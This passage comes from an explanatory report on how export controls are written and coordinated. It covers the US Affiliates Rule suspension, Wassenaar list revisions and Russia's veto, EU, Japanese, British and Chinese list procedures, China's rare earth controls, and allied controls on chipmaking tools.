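The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*. BIS counted indirect ownership and added together the shares held by different listed parties. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a business and another owned 20 percent, the business fell under the rule even though it wasn't listed itself. When the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. Exporters had to trace who owned their foreign customers,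 which can be difficult in countries where companies don't have to disclose their owners.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) states that the suspension resulted from the trade negotiations. BIS had not found a technical error in the rule or concluded that the subsidiaries were harmless, and it promised to keep evaluating the security and foreign policy interests.

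The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. On the afternoon of 5 November, BIS filed an extension to 10 January 2027, so exporters learned four days before the deadline that they would not have to resume checking ownership. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. On 24 November, China extended its own suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

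The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on the Affiliates Rule when it published the rule. More than a year later, BIS wrote that it had not considered them in deciding on the extension but would do so in future rulemakings. The comments could hardly have affected that decision. A compliance manager's account of how hard it is to trace a Chinese company's owners, for example, has little bearing on how long a truce will last.

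### Political control or a failure to explain the rules?

Supporters of the administration can argue that elected leaders were settling a policy dispute, as they should. Export controls are part of foreign policy, and ECRA gives the president broad authority over them. Voters can hold a president, but not a licensing official, responsible for a bad deal with China. On this view, the White House was right to stop the February draft, and a president is entitled to suspend the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions. The remote access control also had support in Congress, where the House had passed a bill with the same aim.

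This argument is strongest for the February draft and the Affiliates Rule, where the White House or the president's negotiations decided the outcome. It is weaker for Megaspeed because, by Bessent's account, several departments disagreed with Commerce for months and nobody settled the matter. Bessent and Lutnick are both appointees, and the president said publicly that he could see both sides.

Critics can argue that companies and foreign governments had little they could rely on. For eighteen months, the published regulations didn't match what BIS enforced, and BIS took a year to clear up doubt about the 2023 requirement. Data center operators who followed BIS's 2009 opinion on remote computing may also wonder whether they were ever complying with the law, because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals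 to Chinese companies.

Even cabinet members seem to have disagreed about what the policy was. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s", as Catalini and Rugaber reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But the January rule had allowed BIS to approve sales of the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. Bessent may have been speaking loosely and meant the whole generation that includes both chips. A company that took him at his word would still have misunderstood the published rule.

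The critics are right about the confusion, but it was avoidable even under political control. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was highly political, yet BIS published it in the Federal Register with start and end dates, so exporters knew which law applied. BIS could have done the same for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Because of its exemption from the APA, it needed no comment period and could have rescinded or suspended the rule within days. It issued a press release instead, perhaps because officials expected to have a replacement ready soon, and then the departments and the White House couldn't agree on one.

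## How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists

Governments write shared control lists through four multilateral regimes, and every member of a regime has to accept a change to its list. No one can overrule a member that objects, whereas the US president can decide when departments disagree about a rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and large drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use items, including most advanced electronics. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

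The Wassenaar Arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) explains that CoCom kept its lists secret and had to approve individual exports. Wassenaar publishes its lists and leaves each license decision to the government concerned. Its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), specifies that the regime is not directed against any state. Its lists therefore describe products, not destinations.

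### From proposal to plenary

Only a government can propose a change to the lists, though the idea may come from a licensing officer, a defense ministry or a company. In the United States, some ideas have come from BIS's advisory committees. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, for example, once put "Wassenaar Proposal Ideas for 2025" on the agenda of an open session.

Evans gives the most detailed public account of what happens next, though it dates from 2014 and the calendar may have shifted since. The government fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the current text, the new text and a technical justification. It also has to address several criteria:

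- whether the item is a key element of military capabilities
- whether countries outside Wassenaar can supply it
- whether governments can control its export in practice
- whether another regime already controls it.

Members must also be able to describe the item clearly and objectively. A 2007 proposal on fiber lasers argued that small battery-powered lasers could become portable weapons for dazzling people, with hazards to the naked eye at hundreds of meters or more. Members who propose loosening a control usually argue that the item no longer meets one of the criteria, for instance because non-members now sell it.

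Governments usually upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The Experts Group, made up of officials and technical specialists, then discusses them in two formal sessions of about two weeks each, one in spring or early summer and one in autumn. It handles about 60 proposals a year on average and sends the harder ones to technical working groups. A poll at the end of the first session shows each government's position. Over the summer, governments negotiate informally to find thresholds they can all accept.

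Company engineers sometimes attend, but only as part of a national delegation, and they must represent their government's position. According to Evans, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more people, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone. A few well-staffed governments probably do much of the drafting for all 42 participating states.

The General Working Group deals with policy and doesn't edit the lists. Its work can be slow. In 2001 it produced a one-paragraph statement that sending controlled technology abroad is risky whatever the medium, and in 2006 two pages on how to control such transfers.

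If the Experts Group agrees on a change in autumn, the text goes to the annual plenary in December, where members take formal decisions. Most officials at the plenary have not taken part in the technical talks, and they have about two days to cover everything from the budget to the lists. The Experts Group therefore tries to settle political objections beforehand. If the group can't agree on a proposal, members drop it or return to it the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can stay under discussion for three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and rework it.

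A missed plenary can delay proposals by a full year. After the pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, BIS had to carry some proposals over to 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Controls, Preparing for Virtual Wassenaar Meetings* (2021).

### From agreement to national law

A plenary decision doesn't bind exporters until their government adopts it. Some countries use the Wassenaar lists directly, so a change can apply at once. Others have to translate the text or fit it into a differently organized list. The United States first puts the changes through interagency review and often rewords them, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*.

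The table shows how long this took in some recent cases. The US dates come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) and *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The EU dates come from the University of Liège (2025) and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

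| Members agreed | Adopted by | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | United States, four technologies | August 2022 | 8 months |
| December 2021 | United States, the rest | February 2023 | 14 months |
| December 2022 | United States | October 2023 | 10 months |
| December 2024 | European Union | November 2025 | 11 months |

The United States took eight years to implement the intrusion software control, far longer than usual. But even a typical delay means that national lists are often out of date. The EU published its 2025 list on 14 November, less than three weeks before Wassenaar members agreed on further changes.

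Negotiation adds to this time. Evans estimates that computer controls in the 1990s took around two years in total to go from proposal to national law, during which a computer's performance was likely to double. Negotiators had to guess how powerful an ordinary computer would be by the time their threshold applied. They also used composite theoretical performance, a measure that CoCom had invented for the purpose. No company used it for anything else, so manufacturers had to make extra measurements to find out whether they needed a license.

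The US measure for AI chips, total processing performance (TPP), avoids the second problem because it uses datasheet figures, but a Wassenaar threshold based on TPP would still have the first problem.

### What members publish and what they keep secret

Members publish their results quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page has the full lists, a summary of the latest changes and the criteria for selecting items. In 2025 the new lists came out on 5 December, the day after the plenary ended, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). The chair also issues a short statement each year, and the website has 25 papers on good practice, covering topics such as company compliance programs and the transit of goods.

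Wassenaar's secretariat writes in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* that members keep the deliberations behind those results in "strict confidence". Outsiders don't see the proposals, poll results, objections or working groups' reports, and there is no official public record of proposals that fail. An engineer can learn from the summary that a laser threshold has changed, but not which country asked for the change, what evidence it gave or what other numbers members considered.

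Members also keep the licensing information they exchange confidential. Under the Initial Elements, they report the licenses they refuse for dual-use exports to non-members, if the reasons for refusal are relevant to Wassenaar's purposes. For ordinary items, they report totals twice a year. For items on a separate sensitive list, they report each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. Other members may still approve the same sale, but a government that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of another's refusal must tell all the members, again within 60 days. This discourages exporters from shopping around for a more lenient government.

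The Initial Elements designate all this information as "privileged diplomatic communications" without giving a reason, but publishing a license refusal could reveal an exporter's business plans, or tell a buyer that a government suspects it and perhaps how the government found out. Evans reports that officials commonly believe technical experts negotiate proposals better away from political attention. Governments may also find it easier to give up a position they never took in public. And a published proposal could set off stockpiling, as leaks about the US control on high-bandwidth memory did in 2024.

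These arguments are weaker once a control is on the public list, because buyers can no longer anticipate it. Yet members still don't publish the justification, even with the sensitive parts removed. Evans argues that governments should involve companies, customs officers and researchers in revising the lists, because they can read the same entry differently. The intrusion software case supports his argument, since the people who noticed the mistake were outside the negotiations.

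*The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that China and several developing countries outside Wassenaar have argued at the United Nations that export control regimes such as Wassenaar unduly restrict exports for peaceful purposes. Many non-members base their own controls on Wassenaar's lists, though they had no vote on them. Wassenaar tries to make up for this with briefings, which explain its decisions to these countries but don't give them a say. Its head of secretariat, Molnár (2026), calls the lists "a public good" in *General Debate Statement* and says Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

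### Russia's veto

Any member can block a change for any reason. Evans notes that, well before 2022, several governments had vetoed every list change in a given year to make a broader political point. The Initial Elements don't provide for majority votes or for expelling a member. In late 2024, the United States and its allies were looking at ways to exclude Russia or work around it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Since all decisions need consensus, Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion.

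Most members regard Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, another member, as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. They have still managed to agree on some changes every year since:

| Plenary | Examples of what members agreed | What reportedly failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor | No details public |
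| 2023 | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components | US proposals on quantum technologies |
| 2024 | A small number of changes | No details public |
| 2025 | Revised entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment | Several additions to the lists |

The evidence that Russia caused these failures comes mostly from its opponents. For the quantum proposals, Brockmann and Héau cite public remarks by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behavior for the small number of changes in 2024. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, also attributes the failed additions to a Russian veto. The accounts agree and are probably right, but confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking them or learning what objections Russia gave.

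The veto can also deter governments from making proposals. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister said that the Netherlands would propose its new controls on chipmaking tools to Wassenaar, but that Russia might block them, making agreement unlikely. A government that expects a veto may not spend months preparing the technical case.

Russia also benefits from the exchange of information. As a member, it can read proposals that show which technologies other governments consider dangerous. The reporting rules cover only exports to non-members, so governments don't have to report the licenses they refuse for sales to Russia. Russia is still entitled to their reports about other buyers. Members may have become more careful about what they share since 2022, though they haven't announced it.

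Wassenaar has still functioned better than the other two regimes that include Russia. In both 2022 and 2023, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime couldn't agree on a public statement after their plenaries. They also had trouble finding chairs Russia would accept, and Brazil ended up chairing both at once. Wassenaar's members have continued to agree on new chairs, and the chair has issued a statement every year since 2022.

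### The 2025 and 2026 plenaries

Members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, with a Japanese chair presiding. They revised the entries on parachutes, paragliders and ceramic composite materials, in addition to those in the table, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They removed certain temperature sensors and some underwater vision and lighting systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant. The statement mentions no changes on quantum computers, advanced chips or the tools to make them.

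South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, which was to mark the regime's thirtieth anniversary. The Arrangement's website still carried the 2025 lists in late November, and members don't appear to have announced any results from the plenary by 5 December.

Russia may no longer be the only obstacle to changing the lists. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and "significantly curtailed" its staff's contacts with foreign governments. The United States used to send one of the largest delegations. If its experts stay at home, proposals could stall even without a veto because no one is available to write or defend them.

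### Is Wassenaar stuck?

Critics can point out that Wassenaar has failed to act on the technologies governments now care about most, such as quantum technologies, where proposals had not passed after years of discussion. SIPRI acknowledges that members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. The regime's defenders answer that it has always been slow, and SIPRI notes that members often need a long time to agree on additions even without a Russian veto.

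The rejection of many proposals isn't new either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also works by consensus and includes Russia, approved 54 of about 120 proposals in a review of its lists from 2010 to 2013, according to Evans. A regime without Russia doesn't necessarily make large changes. In 2023 the Australia Group, which doesn't include Russia, added one chemical to its lists and a detection limit to its entry on toxic gas monitors. The comparison with Wassenaar is loose, because the Australia Group usually considers fewer than a dozen proposals a year. Outsiders can't calculate how much the failure rate of Wassenaar proposals has risen since 2022, because members don't publish failed proposals.

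The lists are useful even when nothing is added to them. They contain more than 1,000 dual-use items, and the EU, Britain and the United States base much of their own lists on them. An exporter with factories in Germany and Japan can expect similar wording in both countries. That wording needs updating, and the 2025 changes to entries on lasers used in car factories and shipyards probably affected more companies than a quantum control would have. Russia doesn't block every change, since removing outdated entries also requires consensus and two were removed in 2025.

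Wassenaar still works for maintaining controls that members already share, but governments can't rely on it to add new ones on chips or quantum computers. Its meetings can be useful even when a proposal fails. Members discussed controls there on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, and several governments later adopted those controls on their own, with much of the technical work already done.

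## How the EU, Japan, the UK and China write their lists

Governments have to put Wassenaar decisions into their own law, and they can control items its members never agreed to control. The European Union has a common list but leaves licensing to its 27 member states. Japan normally publishes a draft control and takes comments, while Britain tends to publish the final text a few weeks before it takes effect. China's commerce ministry can announce a control and apply it the same day.

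### The European Union's common list

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 has applied directly in every member state since September 2021. Its Annex I lists more than 1,800 dual-use items, and exporters need authorization to send any of them outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the annex through delegated acts. These are rules the Commission makes itself, under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

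The European Commission consults experts chosen by each member state and then adopts the new list. Parliament and the Council have two months to object. They can reject the whole act but can't amend individual entries. The last three annual updates each took nine to ten weeks from adoption to publication, and most of that time was the objection period.

The Commission received this power for five years, until September 2026. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. The Commission was due to report on its use of the power by December 2025, but its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on delegated acts is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for objecting had passed. The delay probably made no difference, since Parliament and the Council had not blocked any of the seven earlier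 acts.

Member states issue the licenses. In 2024 they authorized dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on how the Regulation is working. They granted 18,549 individual licenses, each for one exporter and one foreign customer, and reported 487 refusals. China accounted for 36 percent of the value of individual licenses, more than any other destination.

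Nearly half of the total value came under global licenses, which cover repeated shipments and often several countries. The Commission doesn't break this value down by item or destination, partly because many global licenses have only estimated or open-ended values. It published the 2024 figures in June 2026, so the data were at least eighteen months old when they came out.

### National lists inside the EU

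Article 9 of the Regulation lets a member state control items outside Annex I to protect public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it for its 2023 controls on chipmaking tools. A state that uses Article 9 notifies the Commission, which publishes the national entries in the EU's Official Journal. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the latest compilation came out in July 2026.

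Article 10 lets other member states rely on those entries. If the Netherlands lists a tool that isn't in Annex I, a Dutch company needs a license to export it. A German company selling the same tool needs one only if the German authorities tell it that the tool may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The Dutch entry therefore gives Germany a legal basis for stopping a particular sale.

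National controls help when one country has the main supplier, as the Netherlands does with ASML. They work less well for products made across the EU, because a buyer refused in one country can try another whose officials haven't heard of the case. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) names seven member states that had adopted national controls on emerging technologies: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Their lists could differ in wording and coverage. In 2025 the Commission recommended that governments share more information about their national lists, but they don't have to.

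### Adding items that Wassenaar couldn't agree on

In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed putting items that the multilateral regimes had failed to adopt into Annex I. This was legally difficult because the Regulation lets the Commission update the annex to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of those regimes. Such commitments normally come from plenary decisions, which Russia could block at Wassenaar.

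The member states got around this by making the commitments without a plenary decision. On 23 May 2025 they told the European Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items, as the Commission explained when it adopted the new list that September. The additions included quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and some advanced chips. Governments had settled the commitments months before the public could read the entries.

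The legal argument is weak because Wassenaar as a body had not agreed to these controls, and Cyprus, an EU member, doesn't belong to Wassenaar. An exporter could ask the EU's courts whether a promise made outside a plenary counts, though none appears to have done so. The Commission also relied on every member state having accepted the commitments, so a single reluctant government might be able to hold up a future update, much as Russia does at Wassenaar. But exporters gained one text for the whole EU in place of several national ones, which was the white paper's aim.

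The Commission used the same method in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September update combined decisions from three regimes with further commitments accepted by member states. New items include equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by the export compliance software company AEB.

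### The Dual-Use Coordination Group

The Commission chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which each member state has a representative. The group met eight times in 2024 and discussed questions that national authorities might otherwise answer differently, such as who counts as the "exporter" and how to control technology sent electronically. It can't overrule a member state's decision on a license.

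The group also sets up technical expert groups. In one, the Surveillance Technology Expert Group, national and Commission officials consider whether a product that isn't in Annex I counts as a cyber-surveillance item. Member states received 320 applications to export such items in 2024 and refused 13. Another body, which met six times that year, brings together licensing authorities and enforcement agencies.

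After discussions in the Coordination Group, the Commission published guidelines in 2024 on how exporters should check sales of surveillance technology and how governments should collect license data. The Commission's annual report gives the dates and subjects of the group's meetings but not what each government argued, so a company can learn that officials discussed its problem but not which country opposed a solution.

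The group can consult exporters, brokers and others affected by the rules, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary of the Regulation. The Regulation doesn't require public comment on each list update, and the Commission has mostly asked the public about broader policy. Its consultation on the 2024 white paper lasted nearly three months and drew 23 replies. By comparison, BIS received more than 260 comments on its proposed intrusion software rule in 2015, perhaps because companies have more to say when they can see the exact wording that would cover their products.

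In June 2026 the Commission started an overall evaluation of the Regulation. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* says the evaluation will examine, among other things, whether the rules have burdened trade unnecessarily and whether exporters in different member states compete on equal terms. A consultation for people who work with the rules ran until 11 September, and one for the general public until 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission said changes might be needed but doesn't appear to have proposed a new regulation yet.

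### Japan

Japan's controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 and have three layers. The act requires a license for exports that could threaten international peace and security. Cabinet orders name the broad types of goods and technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) then sets the technical limits in its own ordinances. Every minister must agree to a cabinet order, but METI can change a technical limit without a Cabinet decision.

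A subcommittee of METI's Industrial Structure Council, with members from universities and business, advises on policy. It is better suited to questions such as how far exporters should investigate their customers than to the right threshold for a particular machine. In April 2024, for example, it recommended wider controls on unlisted goods that could end up in conventional weapons, and METI's new rules on these goods took effect in October 2025. Companies also work through CISTEC, a nonprofit center that helps exporters follow the rules and passes their views to METI.

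Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft order or ordinance. The ministry must consider the comments and publish the results with its reasons. The act applies to ordinary changes to the control list, whereas Congress exempted BIS from the American law of the same name.

METI followed this procedure for chipmaking equipment in 2023, after Japan had reached an understanding with the United States and the Netherlands:

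- **31 March:** METI published a draft ordinance covering 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films, etching and lithography.
- **29 April:** The comment period ended.
- **23 May:** METI issued the final ordinance, still with 23 types.
- **23 July:** The ordinance took effect.

The ordinance didn't name China, and the trade minister said METI had no particular country in mind. But exporters could use simpler bulk licenses for 42 countries and regions, which did not include China. An engineer could comment on whether the draft described a machine accurately, but the draft gave little official reasoning for why Chinese factories shouldn't have that machine.

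Chinese buyers had nearly four months between Japan's draft rule and the day it took effect. Part of the delay came from taking comments first, but Japan also chose to wait two months after issuing the final text and could have shortened that wait. In October 2022, BIS had controlled similar American tools within days of announcing its rule.

Japanese exporters can challenge license refusals in court. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully refused licenses for goods bound for a trade fair in China. The government had refused them because of its CoCom commitments, but the court read the act as allowing restrictions only for economic reasons. The exhibitors received no damages, because the court found that the minister hadn't been negligent. In 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers,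 Japan's parliament added international peace and security to the act as grounds for restricting exports. A similar challenge would therefore be much harder to win today.

### The United Kingdom

Britain keeps much of the EU list it inherited when it left the EU and adds items of its own under the Export Control Act 2002. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, handles licenses. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence advise on them, and the business and trade secretary is formally responsible for the decisions. If officials can't agree, ministers decide.

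Northern Ireland is an exception because Regulation 2021/821 still applies there under the Brexit agreements. British officials therefore apply the EU's list to goods exported from Northern Ireland to countries outside the EU. They can see which similar sales EU governments have refused, and consult those governments, through a secure system that the Commission built for this purpose.

Ministers change the British list by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. They lay the text before Parliament, normally at least 21 days before it takes effect. Either house can annul it, but this almost never happens, and the House of Commons last annulled one in 1979. The law doesn't require ministers to publish a draft first.

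The British government laid new controls on quantum and semiconductor technology before Parliament in March 2024, and they took effect on 1 April. They covered certain quantum computers, electronics that work at extremely low temperatures, and microscopes designed for imaging chips. One entry applied to quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, if their error rate was low enough. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada adopted the same threshold. New Scientist magazine requested the reasoning behind the threshold under freedom of information law, but the British government refused on national security grounds.

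The threshold was already public, so exporters could see exactly what was controlled. This weakens the case for secrecy on the grounds that the number might reveal what British intelligence could break or build. The government published an explanatory memorandum with the instrument, but it explained only the purpose of the controls and didn't justify each technical limit. Without that explanation, researchers couldn't say whether the threshold was too low.

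The British government followed a similar timetable in 2025. It laid another set of amendments before Parliament on 17 November, to take effect on 16 December, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025). The amendments matched the British list to international commitments and recent EU changes. Because the control lists are spread over several pieces of legislation, the government also publishes a consolidated summary for exporters.

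Britain is more open about licensing. The government publishes quarterly statistics, including destinations and the numbers of licenses granted and refused. Courts can also review its decisions. In 2019 the Court of Appeal found that ministers had used an irrational process to license arms sales to Saudi Arabia, because they hadn't assessed whether past Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken international law. The judges heard some of the evidence in closed sessions, and courts could handle secret evidence about a dual-use license in the same way.

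### China

China used to have separate rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related exports. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) created a common framework that took effect in December 2020. NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* records that China consulted the public on the law itself for a month in 2017 and later released two more drafts for comment.

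The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on 1 December 2024, sets out how the government writes its dual-use list. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) writes and revises the list with other departments. MOFCOM may ask companies and trade associations for their opinions and survey industry, but is not required to. It must set up a panel of experts, who have to keep state and trade secrets confidential.

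In China, a national coordination mechanism guides the departments and handles major questions. The regulation doesn't specify who belongs to it, how it votes or whether it publishes anything. Important policies need approval from the State Council, which is the cabinet, and sometimes also from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The military can therefore take part in decisions at the highest level, but outsiders can't tell when it has done so.

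MOFCOM can also control an item that isn't on the list, with approval from the same two bodies. This temporary control lasts up to two years, and MOFCOM can extend it twice, for a maximum of six years. MOFCOM must then cancel it or move the item to the permanent list. It has to announce temporary controls, but the regulation requires neither a comment period nor a delay before they take effect.

MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a license application. That limit doesn't apply if the case goes to the State Council, and time spent on expert advice or checks on the buyer doesn't count toward it. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, warns that MOFCOM often exceeds its published timelines. An exporter can ask the authorities to reconsider a refusal, but the 2020 law makes that second decision final, so courts can't review it.

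The 2024 regulation also allows China to control goods made outside the country. Covington's *China promulgates new dual use export control regulations* (2024) compares this to the US rules on foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. China used this power on a large scale in October 2025.

### The rare earth controls

Rare earths are a group of metals used in products such as magnets, lasers and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them. On 9 October it announced six notices extending the controls to five more rare earths, technology and equipment for processing rare earths, some lithium battery products and some industrial diamonds.

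The most far-reaching notice covered goods made in other countries. A company outside China would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The comparable US threshold is usually 10 or 25 percent. For example, a German manufacturer selling a motor to a Brazilian customer might have had to trace the origin of a few grams of metal.

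MOFCOM said that foreign organizations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, which is a normal reason for a dual-use control. But the notices came nine days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule, and China gave them up in trade talks a month later. MOFCOM must have prepared notices this detailed well before the US rule appeared, so the rule may have affected when China announced them more than what they contained. MOFCOM did not invite comments, and some of the controls took effect immediately, with others due to follow in November and December.

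After President Xi met President Trump in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, MOFCOM extended it until 10 January 2027 in a short statement that gave no further details (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The US suspension of the Affiliates Rule runs through the same date.

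The April controls are still in force. They require licenses to export dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for heat-resistant magnets, according to the Global Rift newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chinese officials can therefore delay supplies to particular buyers even while the wider controls are suspended.

China has separately suspended a December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The suspended clause also imposed stricter checks on graphite exports, Xinhua reports. The notice extending the suspension to 27 January 2027, which Xinhua reprinted in full, is one sentence long and gives no reason.

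MOFCOM sometimes states its motives more openly when it lists companies. In July 2026 it banned dual-use exports to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The formal announcement cited national security and non-proliferation, but a spokesperson said the ban was a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

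### Comparison with the United States

BIS often explains its rules in more detail than the other governments. The long introductions to its chip rules discuss how Chinese companies got around earlier limits, while the British government wouldn't explain its qubit threshold. But American exporters have less access to the courts than Japanese or British ones. If they are refused a license, they can bring only a few narrow claims in court, which puts them closer to Chinese exporters.

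Japan is the only one of the five that normally has to publish a draft list change for comment. Its 2023 rule suggests that a government can do this even for a politically sensitive control on chipmaking tools, if it is willing to give buyers several months' notice. The EU and Britain instead let legislators reject a list after officials have finished the text, but legislators rarely use the power.

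| | Comment before a list change | Published reasons | Court review | License statistics | Who settles disputes among ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Member states' experts; no duty to ask the public | General explanation of the update | EU courts for the list, national courts for licenses | Yearly, but late and with gaps | Each member state for its own licenses |
| Japan | Normally at least 30 days | Replies to comments; little on policy | Yes | Few details | The Cabinet for its orders; METI for technical limits |
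| UK | Not required | Explanatory memorandum; few technical reasons | Yes, with closed sessions for secret evidence | Quarterly | Ministers |
| China | Optional | Usually a brief reference to national security | None for license refusals | No regular detailed figures | The coordination mechanism, then the State Council, sometimes with the Central Military Commission |
| United States | Optional, except when identifying Section 1758 technologies | Often detailed | Very limited | Annual report to Congress, often late | Committees and then the president for licenses; the White House for draft rules |

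## How allied governments coordinate controls outside the regimes

Governments that can't get a control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member must agree, can each adopt the same control under their own law. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls these controls "plurilateral". The United States has sought them by offering easier trade to countries that match its rules, applying its own law to foreign companies, and trying to convince allies that they face the same danger.

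### Why a control by one country can fail

Suppose a Chinese factory wants 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each. It buys 50 from an American company, 30 from a Japanese one and 20 from a Korean one. If the United States bans the American company's sales and the other two companies can make 50 more machines between them, the factory still gets 100. The American company loses $250 million a year in sales. Its competitors gain the same amount and can spend some of it developing better machines.

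Now suppose Japan joins the ban and the Korean company can raise its output only to 40 machines. The factory gets 40 instead of 100, so the control works much better. But the Japanese company loses $150 million in sales, and the Korean company earns $100 million more than it did before the bans, which gives South Korea a good reason to stay out.

Foreign competitors often need years to match an American product, so one country's control can work for a while. It can work for longer if that country has the only supplier, as the Netherlands does for the most advanced lithography machines. Wolf, a former BIS official and now a trade lawyer, argues that US-only controls eventually fail because they encourage everyone, including American companies, to develop the technology outside the United States without American parts. He also told the commission that no ally would adopt a control just to help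 US industry.

### The controls on chipmaking tools

Three of the five largest makers of chipmaking tools are American; the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of some American tools, and of almost any US item bound for a factory that made advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a license before helping those factories, even if the work involved only foreign tools. ASML told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but it and Tokyo Electron could still ship most of their machines from home.

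The United States could have tried to stop those shipments with the foreign direct product rule. It negotiated first.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricted tools and Americans' work for advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2023 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Reached an understanding, without publishing a text |
| July 2023 | Japan | Controlled 23 types of equipment |
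| September 2023 | Netherlands | Controlled newer immersion lithography machines and some other tools |
| October 2023 | United States | Claimed control over two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended its law to more foreign-made tools, with exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and others |
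| April 2025 | Netherlands | Added more measuring and inspection equipment |

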